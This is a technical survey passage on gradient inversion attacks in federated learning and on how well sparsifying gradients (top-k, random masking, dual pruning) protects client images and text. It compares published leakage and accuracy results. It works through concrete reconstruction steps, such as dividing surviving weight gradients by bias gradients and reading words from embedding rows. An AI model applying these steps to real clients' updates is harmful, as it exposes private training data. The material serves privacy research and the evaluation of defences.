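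Xue and colleagues blame this closeness for top-k's weakness as a defence. When they ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues against a ResNet-18, the reconstructions got worse on PSNR, MSE, LPIPS and SSIM alike as the relative distance grew. They also give a lower bound on the error of a reconstruction $x'$:

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert \ge \frac{\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert}{\lVert \partial g/\partial x\rVert}$$

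They call the result non-rigorous. It also assumes that the gradient of $x'$ matches the gradient the client sent, including the zeros. An attacker who compares only the surviving entries has no reason to look for such an image, since the private image already fits those entries perfectly. With a random mask at $p = 0.99$, the private image's cosine distance, as used by Geiping and colleagues, is about 0.9 if the attacker counts the zeros as measurements, but 0 if the attacker applies the same mask to the dummy gradient.

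Rescaling shows why distance is a poor measure of protection. If the client divides the surviving values by $1-p$, the typical relative distance rises from $\sqrt{p}$ to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is almost 10 at $p = 0.99$. This hides nothing more, because the server knows $p$ and can undo the rescaling by multiplying the values by $1-p$.

### Counting values against unknowns

One can also treat each surviving value as an equation about the private data and count the equations. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 unknown values, three for each pixel. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked a LeNet with about 15,000 parameters and a ResNet-20 with about 270,000. The larger ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

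| Network | Values sent at p = 0.99 | Values per unknown, one image | p at which values equal unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 150 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-20 | 2,700 | 0.9 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-18 | 110,000 | 36 | 0.9997 |

The same $p$ therefore leaves one network with far fewer equations than unknowns and another with far more. Each extra image in a batch adds 3,072 unknowns, so ResNet-18 at $p = 0.99$ first has fewer surviving values than unknowns at a batch size of 36.

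Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that if an update has fewer values than the batch has unknowns, other batches arbitrarily close to the private one produce exactly the same update. The theorem assumes that the update varies smoothly with the data and that the number of independent equations stays constant near the private batch. It extends to random masking if the number of surviving values replaces the number of parameters, because a fixed mask only shortens the list of values. It usually extends to top-k too, because a small enough change to an image does not alter which values are largest.

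However, an almost identical image is just as damaging to privacy. Zhang and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum distance between the indistinguishable batches and does not rule out an accurate approximate reconstruction. It also does not account for anything else the attacker knows. Real photographs have smooth surfaces and familiar shapes, so an attacker who has learned these patterns needs far fewer than 3,072 equations. Wu and colleagues trained a network to turn gradients into images. Its mean squared error was 0.029 with LeNet's 150 surviving values and 0.004 with the full gradient.

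Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee recovery either. Geiping and colleagues note that the difficulty also depends on how non-linear the equations are and how much they magnify small errors. When they widened a ResNet-18 from 16 to 128 channels, which gives it roughly 64 times as many parameters, the PSNR rose only from 19 dB to almost 23 dB. Some ambiguities remain however many values survive. In a network that processes every shifted copy of an image the same way, their attack could not recover the object's position.

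What the surviving values reveal also depends on which layers they are in. *R-GAP* (2020) describes an attack that works backwards from the output to the image, using equations from two sources to recover each layer's input. One source is the layer's gradient, and the other is its weights, which relate the input to the output that the attack has already recovered. The paper shows that if a layer near the image has too few equations from the two sources combined, a surplus in later layers cannot make up for it. A mask removes only gradient equations, since the server already has the weights.

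Its analysis also predicted which part of a ResNet-18 mattered most for reconstruction. Cutting one shortcut connection there nearly tripled the reconstruction error, while cutting a shortcut elsewhere made no noticeable difference. Neither change hurt accuracy. Zeroing the same fraction of the gradient can therefore give different levels of protection in two networks with similar parameter counts.

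### A fully connected layer with gaps

An attacker can recover one input value exactly by dividing one weight gradient by the bias gradient of the same row, as a lemma in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) confirms. The division uses no other weight gradients in the row, so it still works if the client has withheld most of them.

Under random masking, the weight gradient and the bias gradient of a given row both survive with probability $(1-p)^2$. Suppose $r$ rows are active, meaning that their output error is not zero. The attacker misses input value $m$ only if the pair is incomplete in all of them, so the probability of recovering it is

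$$1-\left(1-(1-p)^2\right)^r$$

With 100 active rows, this probability is nearly 100% at $p = 0.4$, 63% at $p = 0.9$ and 1% at $p = 0.99$. If the layer is the first in the network, the attacker recovers the same shares of the image's pixel values exactly, on average.

The calculation assumes that the client computes the gradient from one example, that the layer has biases and the client masks them at the same rate as the weights, and that the server can tell a withheld value from a true zero. If the client doesn't mask the biases, one surviving weight gradient is enough to recover each input value, and the probability of recovering it rises to $1-p^r$.

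Even with masked biases, the formula understates what an attacker can recover, because the rows share the same input. Take the input (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and two rows with output errors of −0.4 and 0.5:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.4 |
| Row 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose a random mask lets through −0.08 and −0.28 from row 1, and 0.35 and 0.5 from row 2.

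1. Row 2 has its bias gradient, so 0.35 / 0.5 gives the second input value, 0.7.
2. Row 1 has no bias gradient, but −0.28 / 0.7 gives its output error, −0.4.
3. Then −0.08 / −0.4 gives the first input value, 0.2.

Only the third value remains unknown, because its weight gradient did not survive in either row. In a large layer, the attacker can extend these chains across hundreds of rows. With 100 rows, 3,072 non-zero inputs and $p = 0.99$, any two rows have about a one-in-four chance of sharing at least one surviving column, which is enough to link practically all the rows. The attacker then recovers every input value that has at least one surviving weight gradient, a share of $1-p^{100}$, or 63%, compared with 1% for division within a row. At least one bias gradient must also survive to fix the overall scale, which again has a 63% chance. Without one, the attacker gets the same pixels at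 an unknown brightness.

The example also shows that the share of squared length retained does not measure how much the attacker learns. Top-k with the same $p$ of 0.5 would send 0.5, −0.4, 0.35 and −0.28. These values retain 84% of the squared length, compared with 63% for the random mask, but reveal only one input value, 0.7, twice. When inputs lie between 0 and 1, no weight gradient in a row can exceed the row's bias gradient in magnitude. If the client ranks weights and biases together, top-k therefore sends the bias gradient along with almost any weight gradient it keeps. The attacker can then divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover the input value directly. In an image, this recovers the brightest pixels.

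Removing the biases from the model does not prevent gradient inversion. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) shows that an attacker who has recovered the label can compute the last layer's input from that layer's gradient, even without a bias gradient. In a fully connected network, the attacker can then work back layer by layer. Missing gradient values would make each of these steps harder.

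Batches offer more protection because the division then gives a mixture of the inputs. The derivation in *ARES* (2026) shows that the proportions of this mixture depend on the row, so an attacker cannot simply combine pixels from different rows into one picture.

But an attacker who has the complete gradient can undo the mixing. ReLU leaves about half of the output errors at zero, so *SPEAR++* (2025) searches for the one way of separating the mixture that produces that many zeros. On a network with layers 4,000 neurons wide, it recovered all 100 batches of 150 CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but it succeeded on only 7% of batches of 210 images.

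The method starts by factorising the whole weight gradient, so an attacker facing a masked layer would first have to recover the missing values. For a batch of $b$ examples, a layer with $m$ rows and $n$ inputs has a weight gradient with at most $b(m+n-b)$ independent numbers. With 1,000 rows, 3,072 inputs and ten examples, that is 40,620. Random masking leaves about 307,000 values at $p = 0.9$ but only about 31,000 at $p = 0.99$, too few to determine the rest. Having more than 40,620 values would not guarantee recovery, for the same reason as before.

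### Labels and positions

Labels are harder to hide than pixels. In a classifier's last layer, only the correct class has a negative output error, and because the predicted probabilities add up to 1, its size equals the sum of all the others. Xue and colleagues give this imbalance as their second reason for top-k's weakness. In an untrained ten-class model that gives every class a probability of 0.1, the correct class has an error of −0.9 and each of the others has 0.1, so top-k keeps values from the correct class's row of the gradient first.

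Random masking removes values regardless of their size, but for a single example and positive layer inputs, the sign rule of Zhao and colleagues needs only one surviving negative value in the correct class's row to identify the label. A surviving positive value in any other row rules out that row's class. If each value is masked with probability $p = 0.99$, at least one value in the correct row survives 99.4% of the time for a ResNet-18, which has 512 inputs to its last layer, and 47% of the time for a ResNet-20, which has 64. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints* found that the rule does not identify the label every time, so these figures are upper limits on its success rate.

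An attacker may need only the positions of the surviving values. Which 150 of a LeNet's 15,000 parameters survive can carry up to about 1,200 bits of information, or 8 bits per surviving value. This information depends on the training data under top-k, but only on the random draw under random masking. Top-k also limits every withheld value. If the server receives only 8 and −5 from a gradient with eight entries, the other six must lie between −5 and 5.

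Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, tested how much positions alone reveal. They considered a server that adds up the updates inside protected hardware. The server cannot read the values, but by watching which memory addresses the hardware uses, it can learn the top-k positions. The attack has four steps:

1. Take labelled public images that resemble the clients' data.
2. Compute the current model's gradient for each label and note its top-k positions.
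3. Score how closely the client's positions match those of each label, either by their overlap or with a trained classifier.
4. Report the labels with the highest scores.

Each client held two of the 100 labels in CIFAR-100. When a fraction $p = 0.9875$ of the gradient was zeroed, the attack identified a client's labels with about 90% accuracy or better. At $p = 0.997$, which leaves about 600 positions in this model of about 200,000 parameters, the success rate was almost 100%. Zeroing more of the gradient made the leak worse because the few remaining positions were more specific to the label.

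The attack needs suitable public data, though ten images per label were enough on MNIST. It became less reliable at identifying all of a client's labels as their number grew, but the first label it inferred was usually still correct. Kato and colleagues say that random masking doesn't carry this risk because the positions it keeps are unrelated to the data. They regard a magnitude threshold as almost identical to top-k.

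Hiding top-k positions is possible but complicated. *Private Read-Update-Write with Controllable Information Leakage for Storage-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023) shuffles the parameter numbering so that the databases storing the model cannot tell which parameters matter most to a client. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) explains that ordinary secure aggregation does not fit top-k well because all clients would have to send the same positions. However, Kato and colleagues note that different clients' top-k positions hardly overlap in practice.

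### Words in embedding rows

Language models begin with an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token (a word or word fragment). A row affects the result only if its token occurs in the text, so only the rows for those tokens receive a gradient from the input. These rows therefore reveal which words the text contains. Zhu and colleagues called this leak "shallow" because it doesn't reveal the order of the words.

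*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can often restore the word order. Its method, FILM, collects the words from the non-zero rows and gets the length of the longest sentence from a similar table for word positions. A language model then builds a likely sentence from those words, and a final step rearranges its phrases, favouring sentences that have a high probability under the model and produce a small gradient. FILM recovered large parts of sentences from batches of up to 128. Repeated runs on batches of 16 recovered about a third of the sentences.

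Random masking hides few of these words. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each embedding row has 768 numbers, and one surviving value is enough to reveal the row. At $p = 0.99$, the chance that masking removes the whole row is $0.99^{768}$, or about 0.04%. Even at $p = 0.999$, more than half of the words remain visible. This assumes that the model uses the embedding table only for input. If it also uses the table to predict the next word, every row can receive some gradient, and the attacker has to look for rows with unusually large gradients.

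Freezing the embedding table removes the leak because the client then has no embedding gradient to send. Gupta and colleagues found that this stopped the FILM attack with little loss of accuracy when training started from a public pretrained model. The loss was larger when they trained from scratch.

### Text from part of a transformer's gradient

Self-attention layers can leak the text even without the embedding gradient, and *DAGER* (2024) uses their gradients to recover it exactly. The gradient of a weight matrix in these layers is a sum with one term per input token. If the text has few enough tokens, the vectors that could have contributed to this sum occupy only a small part of the available space, so the attacker can test every token in the vocabulary and discard those that do not fit.

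Scattered zeros interfere with this test. In a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second row is twice the first. If the client withholds the 4, the rows become (1, 2) and (2, 0), and the second is no longer a multiple of the first. *DAGER* shows that withholding one whole layer is not enough, but its success does not carry over directly to a mask that zeroes scattered values in every layer.

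The evidence on such masks comes from Wu and colleagues, who froze the embedding table, applied top-k at $p = 0.99$, and trained a network to predict each token from the surviving values. They used TAG, a gradient-matching attack for text, as the baseline. They tested the attacks on BERT, a large language model, with short sentences from the CoLA dataset, and on a three-layer transformer with 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The client sent the gradient of one text at a time.

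| Attack | Tokens correct, full gradient | Tokens correct, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA: trained on similar sentences | 61.9% | 58.9% |
| CoLA: trained on random words | 52.0% | 38.7% |
| CoLA: TAG | 8.4% | 5.7% |
| Wikipedia: trained on similar text | 89.6% | 70.8% |
| Wikipedia: trained on random words | 91.1% | 86.2% |
| Wikipedia: TAG | 74.1% | 34.3% |

An attack trained on similar sentences can guess some common words without the gradient, so the change between the columns is more informative than the 58.9% itself. For the random-word rows, Wu and colleagues drew each training token independently according to its frequency, so the attack could not learn sentence patterns. It still recovered 86.2% of the Wikipedia tokens from 1% of the gradient.

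This is less surprising given how few unknowns there are. Specifying 16 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes about 250 bits, while the small transformer, which has about 1.1 million trainable parameters, still sends about 11,000 values at $p = 0.99$. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their theorem does not automatically apply to text, because a token can only be changed by replacing it with another, and there may be no other valid text that produces the same gradient.

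### Accumulation over rounds

A server that sees the same client repeatedly can collect more. With a fresh random mask in every round, the chance that it sees a given position at least once in $T$ rounds is

$$1-p^T$$

At $p = 0.9$, the server has received 90% of the gradient's coordinates at least once after 22 rounds. At $p = 0.99$, this takes about 230 rounds. If the weights and the batch stayed the same, the server could combine the values from each round and eventually reconstruct almost all of the gradient.

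In practice, the weights change after every round, so the server cannot simply combine surviving values from different rounds into one gradient. But it knows the weights it sent each time, so it can search for one image whose gradients under those weights match the surviving values in every round. A LeNet at $p = 0.99$ sends 150 values per round. If a client trains on the same image for 21 rounds, the server has 3,150 equations for the image's 3,072 unknowns, though some of the equations may be redundant.

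At a fully connected first layer, changing weights provide even less protection. The output errors change from round to round, but the division always returns the same input. If an example is used in $T$ rounds, the server has $rT$ rows instead of $r$. With 100 active rows and $p = 0.99$, division within rows recovers 1% of the pixels after one round and 63% after 100 rounds. Chains across rows recover more than 99% after five rounds if the rows remain linked.

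Changing batches are a better obstacle because new images add new unknowns. A hospital that computes its gradient over the same small dataset in every round is much more exposed than a phone that takes part once, which gives the server nothing to accumulate. Random crops and flips help somewhat by altering the images each time, though the server may be able to account for them. Combining rounds also does not help every attack. Kato and colleagues found that a classifier using the positions from all rounds together did about as well as separate classifiers for each round.

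With error feedback, the server also receives values that top-k alone would never send. Suppose the eight-number gradient stays the same, the learning rate is 1 and the client sends two values per round, with ties going to the earlier position. By round 19, the client has sent a value from every position at least once. The seventh value, −0.5, arrives in round 18 as −9, and the server can recover it exactly by dividing by 18.

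When the weights and batches change, the delayed value is a sum of gradients from every round since the client last sent that position. The server then has one equation involving all the examples from those rounds, which is much harder to use. If the client reuses the same few examples, though, the server keeps receiving new equations while the number of unknowns stays fixed.

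## Measured leakage and accuracy as the zeroed fraction rises

Most published tests of sparsification as a defence use magnitude pruning, though Kim and Park tested random masking. The zeroed fraction reported as sufficient in these tests ranges from $p = 0.2$ to $p = 0.9999$. Much of that range comes from differences between the attacks, and the lowest thresholds come from attacks that fail easily.

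### A threshold of 20%, often cited as 70%

Zhu and colleagues ran the first test in 2019, in the paper that introduced DLG. They zeroed between 1% and 70% of the gradient, smallest values first. Zeroing up to 10% had almost no effect on the reconstructions. At 20% they had obvious artefacts, and above that they were no longer recognisable. Zhu and colleagues put the attack's maximum tolerance at around 20%.

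Later papers often wrongly give the threshold as 70%. Examples are Huang and colleagues' paper and *GI-SMN* (Qian, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which presents a newer attack. The original paper by Zhu and colleagues has no such finding, and 70% is the largest fraction they tried. *PRECODE* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2021) correctly gives the threshold as 20%.

Neither number is a safe setting. If the values in a gradient follow a bell curve, the smallest 20% account for only about 0.4% of its squared length. The ResNet-56 in the DLG test has roughly 850,000 parameters, so a client that zeroes 20% of them still sends about 680,000 values, while a CIFAR-100 image has only 3,072 unknowns. The remaining values very likely held enough information to recover the image, so the search must have failed for some other reason.

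One likely reason is that DLG treats the zeros as measurements. Another is its optimiser, L-BFGS. When Scheliga and colleagues ran a similar attack with L-BFGS, it was slow and gave comparatively poor reconstructions even from undefended models. They switched to Adam, which Geiping and colleagues had used.

Zhu and colleagues called compression a practical defence without measuring the accuracy of a model trained with pruned gradients. They relied on earlier work on saving bandwidth, which had used error feedback to zero more than 99% of the gradient without losing accuracy, far above the 20% their attack could tolerate. Their argument fails if a better attack tolerates more than 20%.

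### Leakage and accuracy from p = 0.5 to p = 0.999

The clearest measurements come from Huang and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six different fractions of the gradient zeroed, running each setting five times. They attacked 50 images using Geiping and colleagues' method, in batches of 1, 16 and 32. They tuned the attack's smoothness penalty for pruned gradients, and the attacker knew the labels and the private batch's normalisation statistics. In these respects, the test is close to a worst case for the client.

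Accuracy fell only slightly at first, from 93.37% without pruning to 93.01% at $p = 0.7$, then dropped to 90.57% at $p = 0.9$ and 83.58% at $p = 0.999$. Pruning may not explain the whole drop, because Huang and colleagues also cut the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 for the two largest fractions.

For single images, the average LPIPS rose from 0.19 without pruning to 0.22 at $p = 0.7$, 0.35 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.52 at $p = 0.99$. It was no higher at $p = 0.999$. The best of the 50 reconstructions scored far lower than the average, at 0.02 without pruning and 0.05 at $p = 0.7$, so at least one image still leaked almost perfectly with 70% of the gradient missing. At $p = 0.9$ the best score was 0.14, and Huang and colleagues judged the images still recognisable. They concluded that stopping this attack on CIFAR-10 by pruning alone may require $p = 0.999$ or more, which would lower accuracy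 by about ten points.

Larger batches protected the images more than most levels of pruning did. Without pruning, increasing the batch size from one image to 16 raised the average LPIPS from 0.19 to 0.45. Zeroing 95% of a single image's gradient raised it only to 0.42. In batches of 32, the average rose from 0.45 without pruning to 0.52 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.63 at $p = 0.999$.

At $p = 0.999$, a ResNet-18 client sends about 11,000 values. That is more than three for each unknown pixel value in a single CIFAR-10 image, but only one for every nine in a batch of 32. The poor reconstructions from batches of 32 could therefore be due to lost information. For single images, the attack may have been too weak to use the remaining values.

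Keeping the normalisation statistics private reduced leakage with less loss of accuracy than pruning. In batches of 32 without pruning, it raised the best LPIPS from 0.18 to 0.29. Pruning at $p = 0.9$ raised it to 0.31 when the attacker had the statistics, but lowered accuracy by almost three points. Doing both also gave 0.31, so pruning at this level added very little protection once the client withheld the statistics.

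The best scores are less reliable than the averages, since each depends on one image out of 50. Huang and colleagues report the batch-16 attack twice, described the same way but with different results. At $p = 0.99$, the best LPIPS is 0.47 in the main text and 0.29 in the appendix, while the averages are 0.58 and 0.50. A client concerned about its most exposed image should therefore not read much into a difference of 0.1 in the best score between two settings.

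The threshold also depends on the data and the network. For single MNIST digits and a simple six-layer convolutional network, Huang and colleagues estimated that the client may need $p = 0.9999$ or more. In a much larger test, on batches of 32 ImageNet photographs, *ARES* also found that reconstructions improved as the client kept more of the gradient.

### Adding InstaHide, and the time an attack takes

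Huang and colleagues also combined pruning with InstaHide, which disguises the images before the client computes a gradient. In the version they tested, the client blends each private image with three others from the private dataset in random proportions, then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values. An attacker has to reconstruct the blends first and then separate them. Huang and colleagues made the second step easier by telling the attacker which images were in each blend and in what proportions.

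With a batch size of 32, combining InstaHide with pruning at $p = 0.9$ gave an average LPIPS of 0.73, and 0.65 for the best reconstruction. The reconstructions were almost unrecognisable, and accuracy was 86.10%. The combination gave better privacy and accuracy than pruning alone at $p = 0.999$.

However, most of the benefit came from InstaHide. On its own, it gave an average of 0.69 and a best score of 0.56 with 90.04% accuracy, which already beats pruning alone at $p = 0.999$. Adding the pruning lowered accuracy by four more points but made a visible difference, since Huang and colleagues could still vaguely identify structures in the images when they used InstaHide alone.

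Inverting one gradient takes an estimated 0.25 hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, with or without pruning. Pruning therefore blurred the result but did not slow the attack. An attacker can retry the same gradient with other settings, or attack the next one, in about another 0.25 hours.

For a client with 5,000 images, InstaHide raised the estimated time to recover one image to 934 hours, more than 3,700 times as long as without it. But the known method of separating the blended images recovers the client's whole dataset in the process. Without InstaHide, attacking all 5,000 images in batches of 128 would take about ten hours, so an attacker who wants the whole dataset is slowed by a factor of about 90. This slowdown grows with the size of the dataset, and a faster method of separating the blended images would reduce it.

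### How much accuracy pruning costs

Some other experiments found smaller accuracy losses than Huang and colleagues did, and some found larger ones. In 2020, Wei and colleagues zeroed up to 90% of the gradient on four image datasets and lost very little accuracy. The accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. The largest loss was 1.9 points, on LFW, a set of face photographs. At $p = 0.5$, accuracy on LFW was 1.8 points higher than without pruning.

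Their clients used error feedback, which probably explains why the losses were so small. Error feedback also eventually sends the server most of the withheld values, but Wei and colleagues' attack uses only a single update, so its results are weak evidence of what a server could learn by combining several.

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, measured a much larger loss of accuracy. Federated unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model after someone asks for that data to be deleted. When Zhou and Zhu pruned each client's gradients for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 84.10% to 72.27% at $p = 0.6$ and 62.21% at $p = 0.8$. Huang and colleagues measured a drop of less than half a percentage point at $p = 0.7$ with the same kind of network and dataset.

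The way the data was divided is a more likely cause of this gap than error feedback, which neither paper describes using. Huang and colleagues trained one model on all of CIFAR-10, 128 images at a time. Zhou and Zhu used ten clients, half of which took part in each round and trained locally three times before reporting. In their basic set-up, each client held only eight images. The largest values in such a client's gradient reflect its own few images, and in every round pruning removes the small values that clients have in common. Anyone planning to prune in a real federation should therefore measure the accuracy cost with the data split among clients rather than rely on a figure from centralised training.

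Scheliga and colleagues report the strangest result, that zeroing only the smallest 10% of gradient entries ruined training. The accuracy of a network with four fully connected hidden layers fell from 54.92% to 10.04% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing among ten classes. A LeNet's accuracy fell from 61.19% to 23.40%. They could not train an accurate model at lower fractions either, and dropped pruning from their remaining experiments.

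Zeroing 10% of the gradient seems unlikely to explain these results. The fully connected network uses ReLU, and about half of its neurons output zero for any one image. More than half of the gradient from a single image is therefore already exactly zero, so setting the smallest 10% to zero should change nothing. Yet the average SSIM of the reconstructions from this network fell from 0.99 to 0.42. Both results would make more sense if the client had withheld far more than 10% of the gradient. Whatever the cause, they are poor evidence about the effect of $p = 0.1$.

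Pruning remains a standard baseline for new defences. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) includes it at $p = 0.9$, where it lowered SSIM but also reduced accuracy.

### Why some attacks fail much earlier than others

Wei and colleagues used an attack close to DLG, with the same squared distance and the same L-BFGS optimiser. They made two main changes. The attack works out the label first, and it starts from a small patch of noise repeated across the image instead of independent noise in every pixel. On single images, it survived more pruning than DLG had, but the limit varied by dataset:

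- On MNIST, it succeeded every time at $p = 0.3$ and never at $p = 0.4$.
- On CIFAR-10, it succeeded every time at $p = 0.4$ and never at $p = 0.5$.
- On LFW and CIFAR-100, it succeeded every time at $p = 0.8$ and never at $p = 0.9$.

(In their text, Wei and colleagues describe the attack as still effective at 40% on MNIST and 90% on LFW and CIFAR-100, but their own measurements give a success rate of zero at those settings.)

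The zeroed fraction at which the attack fails varies more with the number of classes than with the network. The MNIST and LFW tests both used a LeNet, and the two CIFAR tests both used a ResNet-20, but the attack kept working at higher fractions on the datasets with 100 or more classes. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that having more classes concentrates the informative gradient values, which makes pruning less likely to remove them.

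The drop in attack success from 100% to 0% in one step is suspicious and may partly result from how success is defined. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the search converges, for example when the distance between the dummy gradient and the received one falls below a fixed threshold. This distance includes the withheld entries, so pruning can keep it above the threshold even for a perfect copy of the private image. At $p = 0.4$, the attack failed by this rule on MNIST with an average SSIM of 0.89 but succeeded on CIFAR-10 with 0.87.

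Reconstruction did fail at higher fractions, with SSIM close to zero on CIFAR-10 from $p = 0.7$. But a ResNet-20 still sends about 81,000 values at that setting, and Huang and colleagues recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 images at $p = 0.9$ from a larger network, using Adam and comparing only the gradients' directions. The optimiser and distance measure therefore plausibly explain why reconstruction failed as early as $p = 0.7$, although the difference in network size could also have contributed.

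Qian and colleagues had more success by searching over the 64 numbers that control an image generator, StyleGAN-XL, instead of 3,072 pixel values. They attacked an untrained ResNet-18, by default with batches of four images and known labels. With the full gradient, batches of four gave a PSNR of 29 to 32 dB, depending on the dataset. Pruning made almost no difference below $p = 0.7$. The PSNR fell by 6% at $p = 0.9$ and was still 20.05 dB at $p = 0.99$.

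The generator makes up for missing gradient values with what it has learned about how pictures look. That knowledge may have been unusually helpful here, because one of the three test datasets was a subset of ImageNet, on which the generator was trained. Qian and colleagues give no accuracy figures, so their test measures leakage but not the effect on accuracy.

They also tried keeping a continuous stretch of the gradient instead of its largest values. Keeping the first 30% weakened the attack considerably, but keeping the first 50% left it about as effective as with no defence. Yet the largest 1% alone had been enough for a rough reconstruction, so which values the client withholds can matter more than how many.

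Research on unlearning shows that leakage depends heavily on what the attacker receives. In Zhou and Zhu's attack, the server never sees the gradient of the deleted image. It estimates that gradient from the client's recorded updates before and after the deletion, then uses the method of Geiping and colleagues to search for an image whose gradient matches the estimate. Above $p = 0.6$, the reconstructions no longer showed anything important about the image, and Zhou and Zhu recommend 0.6 as a compromise, although it lowers accuracy by almost 12 points. However, the estimate was already rough. Even without pruning, reconstructions became blurred when clients deleted four images instead of one.

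*Verifiably Forgotten?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. The client proves the deletion by sending an auditor the difference between each deleted image's exact gradients on the model before and after the deletion. The auditor has trained a network on other images to turn such differences into pictures. Pruning at $p = 0.7$, 0.8 and 0.9 hardly affected the reconstructions, with a mean squared error of about 0.022 and an LPIPS of about 0.38 throughout. The attack first reduces each difference to a few main components, so it probably made little use of the small values. The reconstructions were also fairly coarse without pruning, which left less detail for pruning to remove.

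### Comparing the results

For Huang and colleagues, the table gives the average LPIPS for batches of 1, 16 and 32, with the best reconstruction in brackets.

| Experiment | p | Test accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | above 0.2 | not measured | unrecognisable |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 93.37% | LPIPS 0.19 (0.02), 0.45 (0.18), 0.45 (0.18) |
| same | 0.5 | 93.19% | LPIPS 0.19 (0.02), 0.46 (0.19), 0.46 (0.18) |
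| same | 0.7 | 93.01% | LPIPS 0.22 (0.05), 0.47 (0.19), 0.48 (0.22) |
| same | 0.9 | 90.57% | LPIPS 0.35 (0.14), 0.51 (0.31), 0.52 (0.31) |
| same | 0.95 | 89.92% | LPIPS 0.42 (0.22), 0.55 (0.43), 0.54 (0.43) |
| same | 0.99 | 88.61% | LPIPS 0.52 (0.32), 0.58 (0.47), 0.58 (0.48) |
| same | 0.999 | 83.58% | LPIPS 0.52 (0.36), 0.61 (0.51), 0.63 (0.54) |
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 86.3% | SSIM 0.999 |
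| same | 0.4 | 86.5% | SSIM 0.87 |
| same | 0.5 | 86.8% | SSIM 0.52 |
| same | 0.9 | 85.9% | SSIM 0.002 |
| Wei and colleagues, LFW | 0 | 69.5% | SSIM 0.998 |
| same | 0.8 | 68.3% | SSIM 0.95 |
| same | 0.9 | 67.6% | SSIM 0.004 |
| Scheliga and colleagues, fully connected network | 0 | 54.92% | SSIM 0.99 |
| same | 0.1 | 10.04% | SSIM 0.42 |
| Qian and colleagues | 0.99 | not reported | PSNR 20.05 dB |
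| Zhou and Zhu | 0 | 84.10% | recognisable |
| same | 0.6 | 72.27% | mostly unrecognisable |
| same | 0.8 | 62.21% | unrecognisable |

Only rows from the same experiment and dataset can be compared directly. LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR measure different things, and no formula converts one into another. Accuracy also depends on the network and dataset, and a drop of the same size means something different with error feedback than without it. In Huang and colleagues' results, each column shows the effect of pruning at one batch size, and each row shows the effect of changing the batch size.

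The row for $p = 0$ is needed to interpret the others, because if the attack already fails there, its failure at $p = 0.9$ is not evidence that pruning works. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images by gradient matching from modern, performance-optimised models, even when the gradient comes from a single image and no defence is used. The problem is milder for Scheliga and colleagues' LeNet, where the attack succeeded on only 42% of images with the full gradient, so pruning had less leakage to prevent.

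Even if an attack succeeds at $p = 0$, its failure at higher $p$ doesn't prove that pruning removed the information. In the gradient-matching tests by Zhu, Wei, Huang, Qian, Zhou and their co-authors, the published formulas compare the dummy gradient with everything the client sent, including the zeros. The leakage they measured is therefore a minimum, because a mask-aware attack can recover more from the same surviving values.

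## Masks designed to protect data

Top-k sends the values that matter most for training, which an attacker can also use. Several groups have therefore designed masks that withhold large values, or other values they think reveal the data. These masks often do much better than top-k in tests. But most of the tests use attackers that treat the withheld entries as real gradient values, so it is often unclear how much information the masks remove.

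### Dual gradient pruning

Xue and colleagues remove both ends of the ranking. In each layer, the client does the following:

1. Add the values stored from earlier rounds to the new gradient.
2. Rank the results by absolute value.
3. Withhold a few of the largest and most of the smallest, and send the rest.
4. Store everything withheld for the next round.

In their main tests, the client withholds the largest 5% and the smallest 75%, so $p = 0.8$.

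With the eight-number gradient (8, −5, 3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) and $p = 0.75$, a client that withholds the largest value and the five smallest in magnitude sends only −5 and 3. The withheld values account for 70.5 of the squared length of 104.5, which gives a relative distance of 0.82. Top-k also sends two values, but its relative distance is only 0.39.

Removing the largest gradient values increases the distance and hides some of the large entries that reveal the label. Removing the smallest values reduces accuracy only slightly and raises $p$, which should disrupt a malicious server that relies on relationships between particular gradient values.

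The argument for distance relies on the non-rigorous lower bound on reconstruction error described earlier, which assumes that the attacker matches the whole vector, including the zeros. Xue and colleagues derive the bound from a first-order approximation, in which a small change in the image changes the gradient by roughly the derivative $\partial g/\partial x$ times that change.

Their formal theorem does not close the gap. Suppose an attack would normally come within $\varepsilon$ of the true gradient. With dual pruning, they prove that it comes within

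$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert g\rVert$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest share of the squared length that the rule can withhold. This is an upper limit on the attacker's error, so it allows for a worse reconstruction without proving that there will be one. The version for cosine distance also assumes that the attacker's dummy gradient has no overlap, on average, with the withheld part of the true gradient. A perfect reconstruction would match that part exactly.

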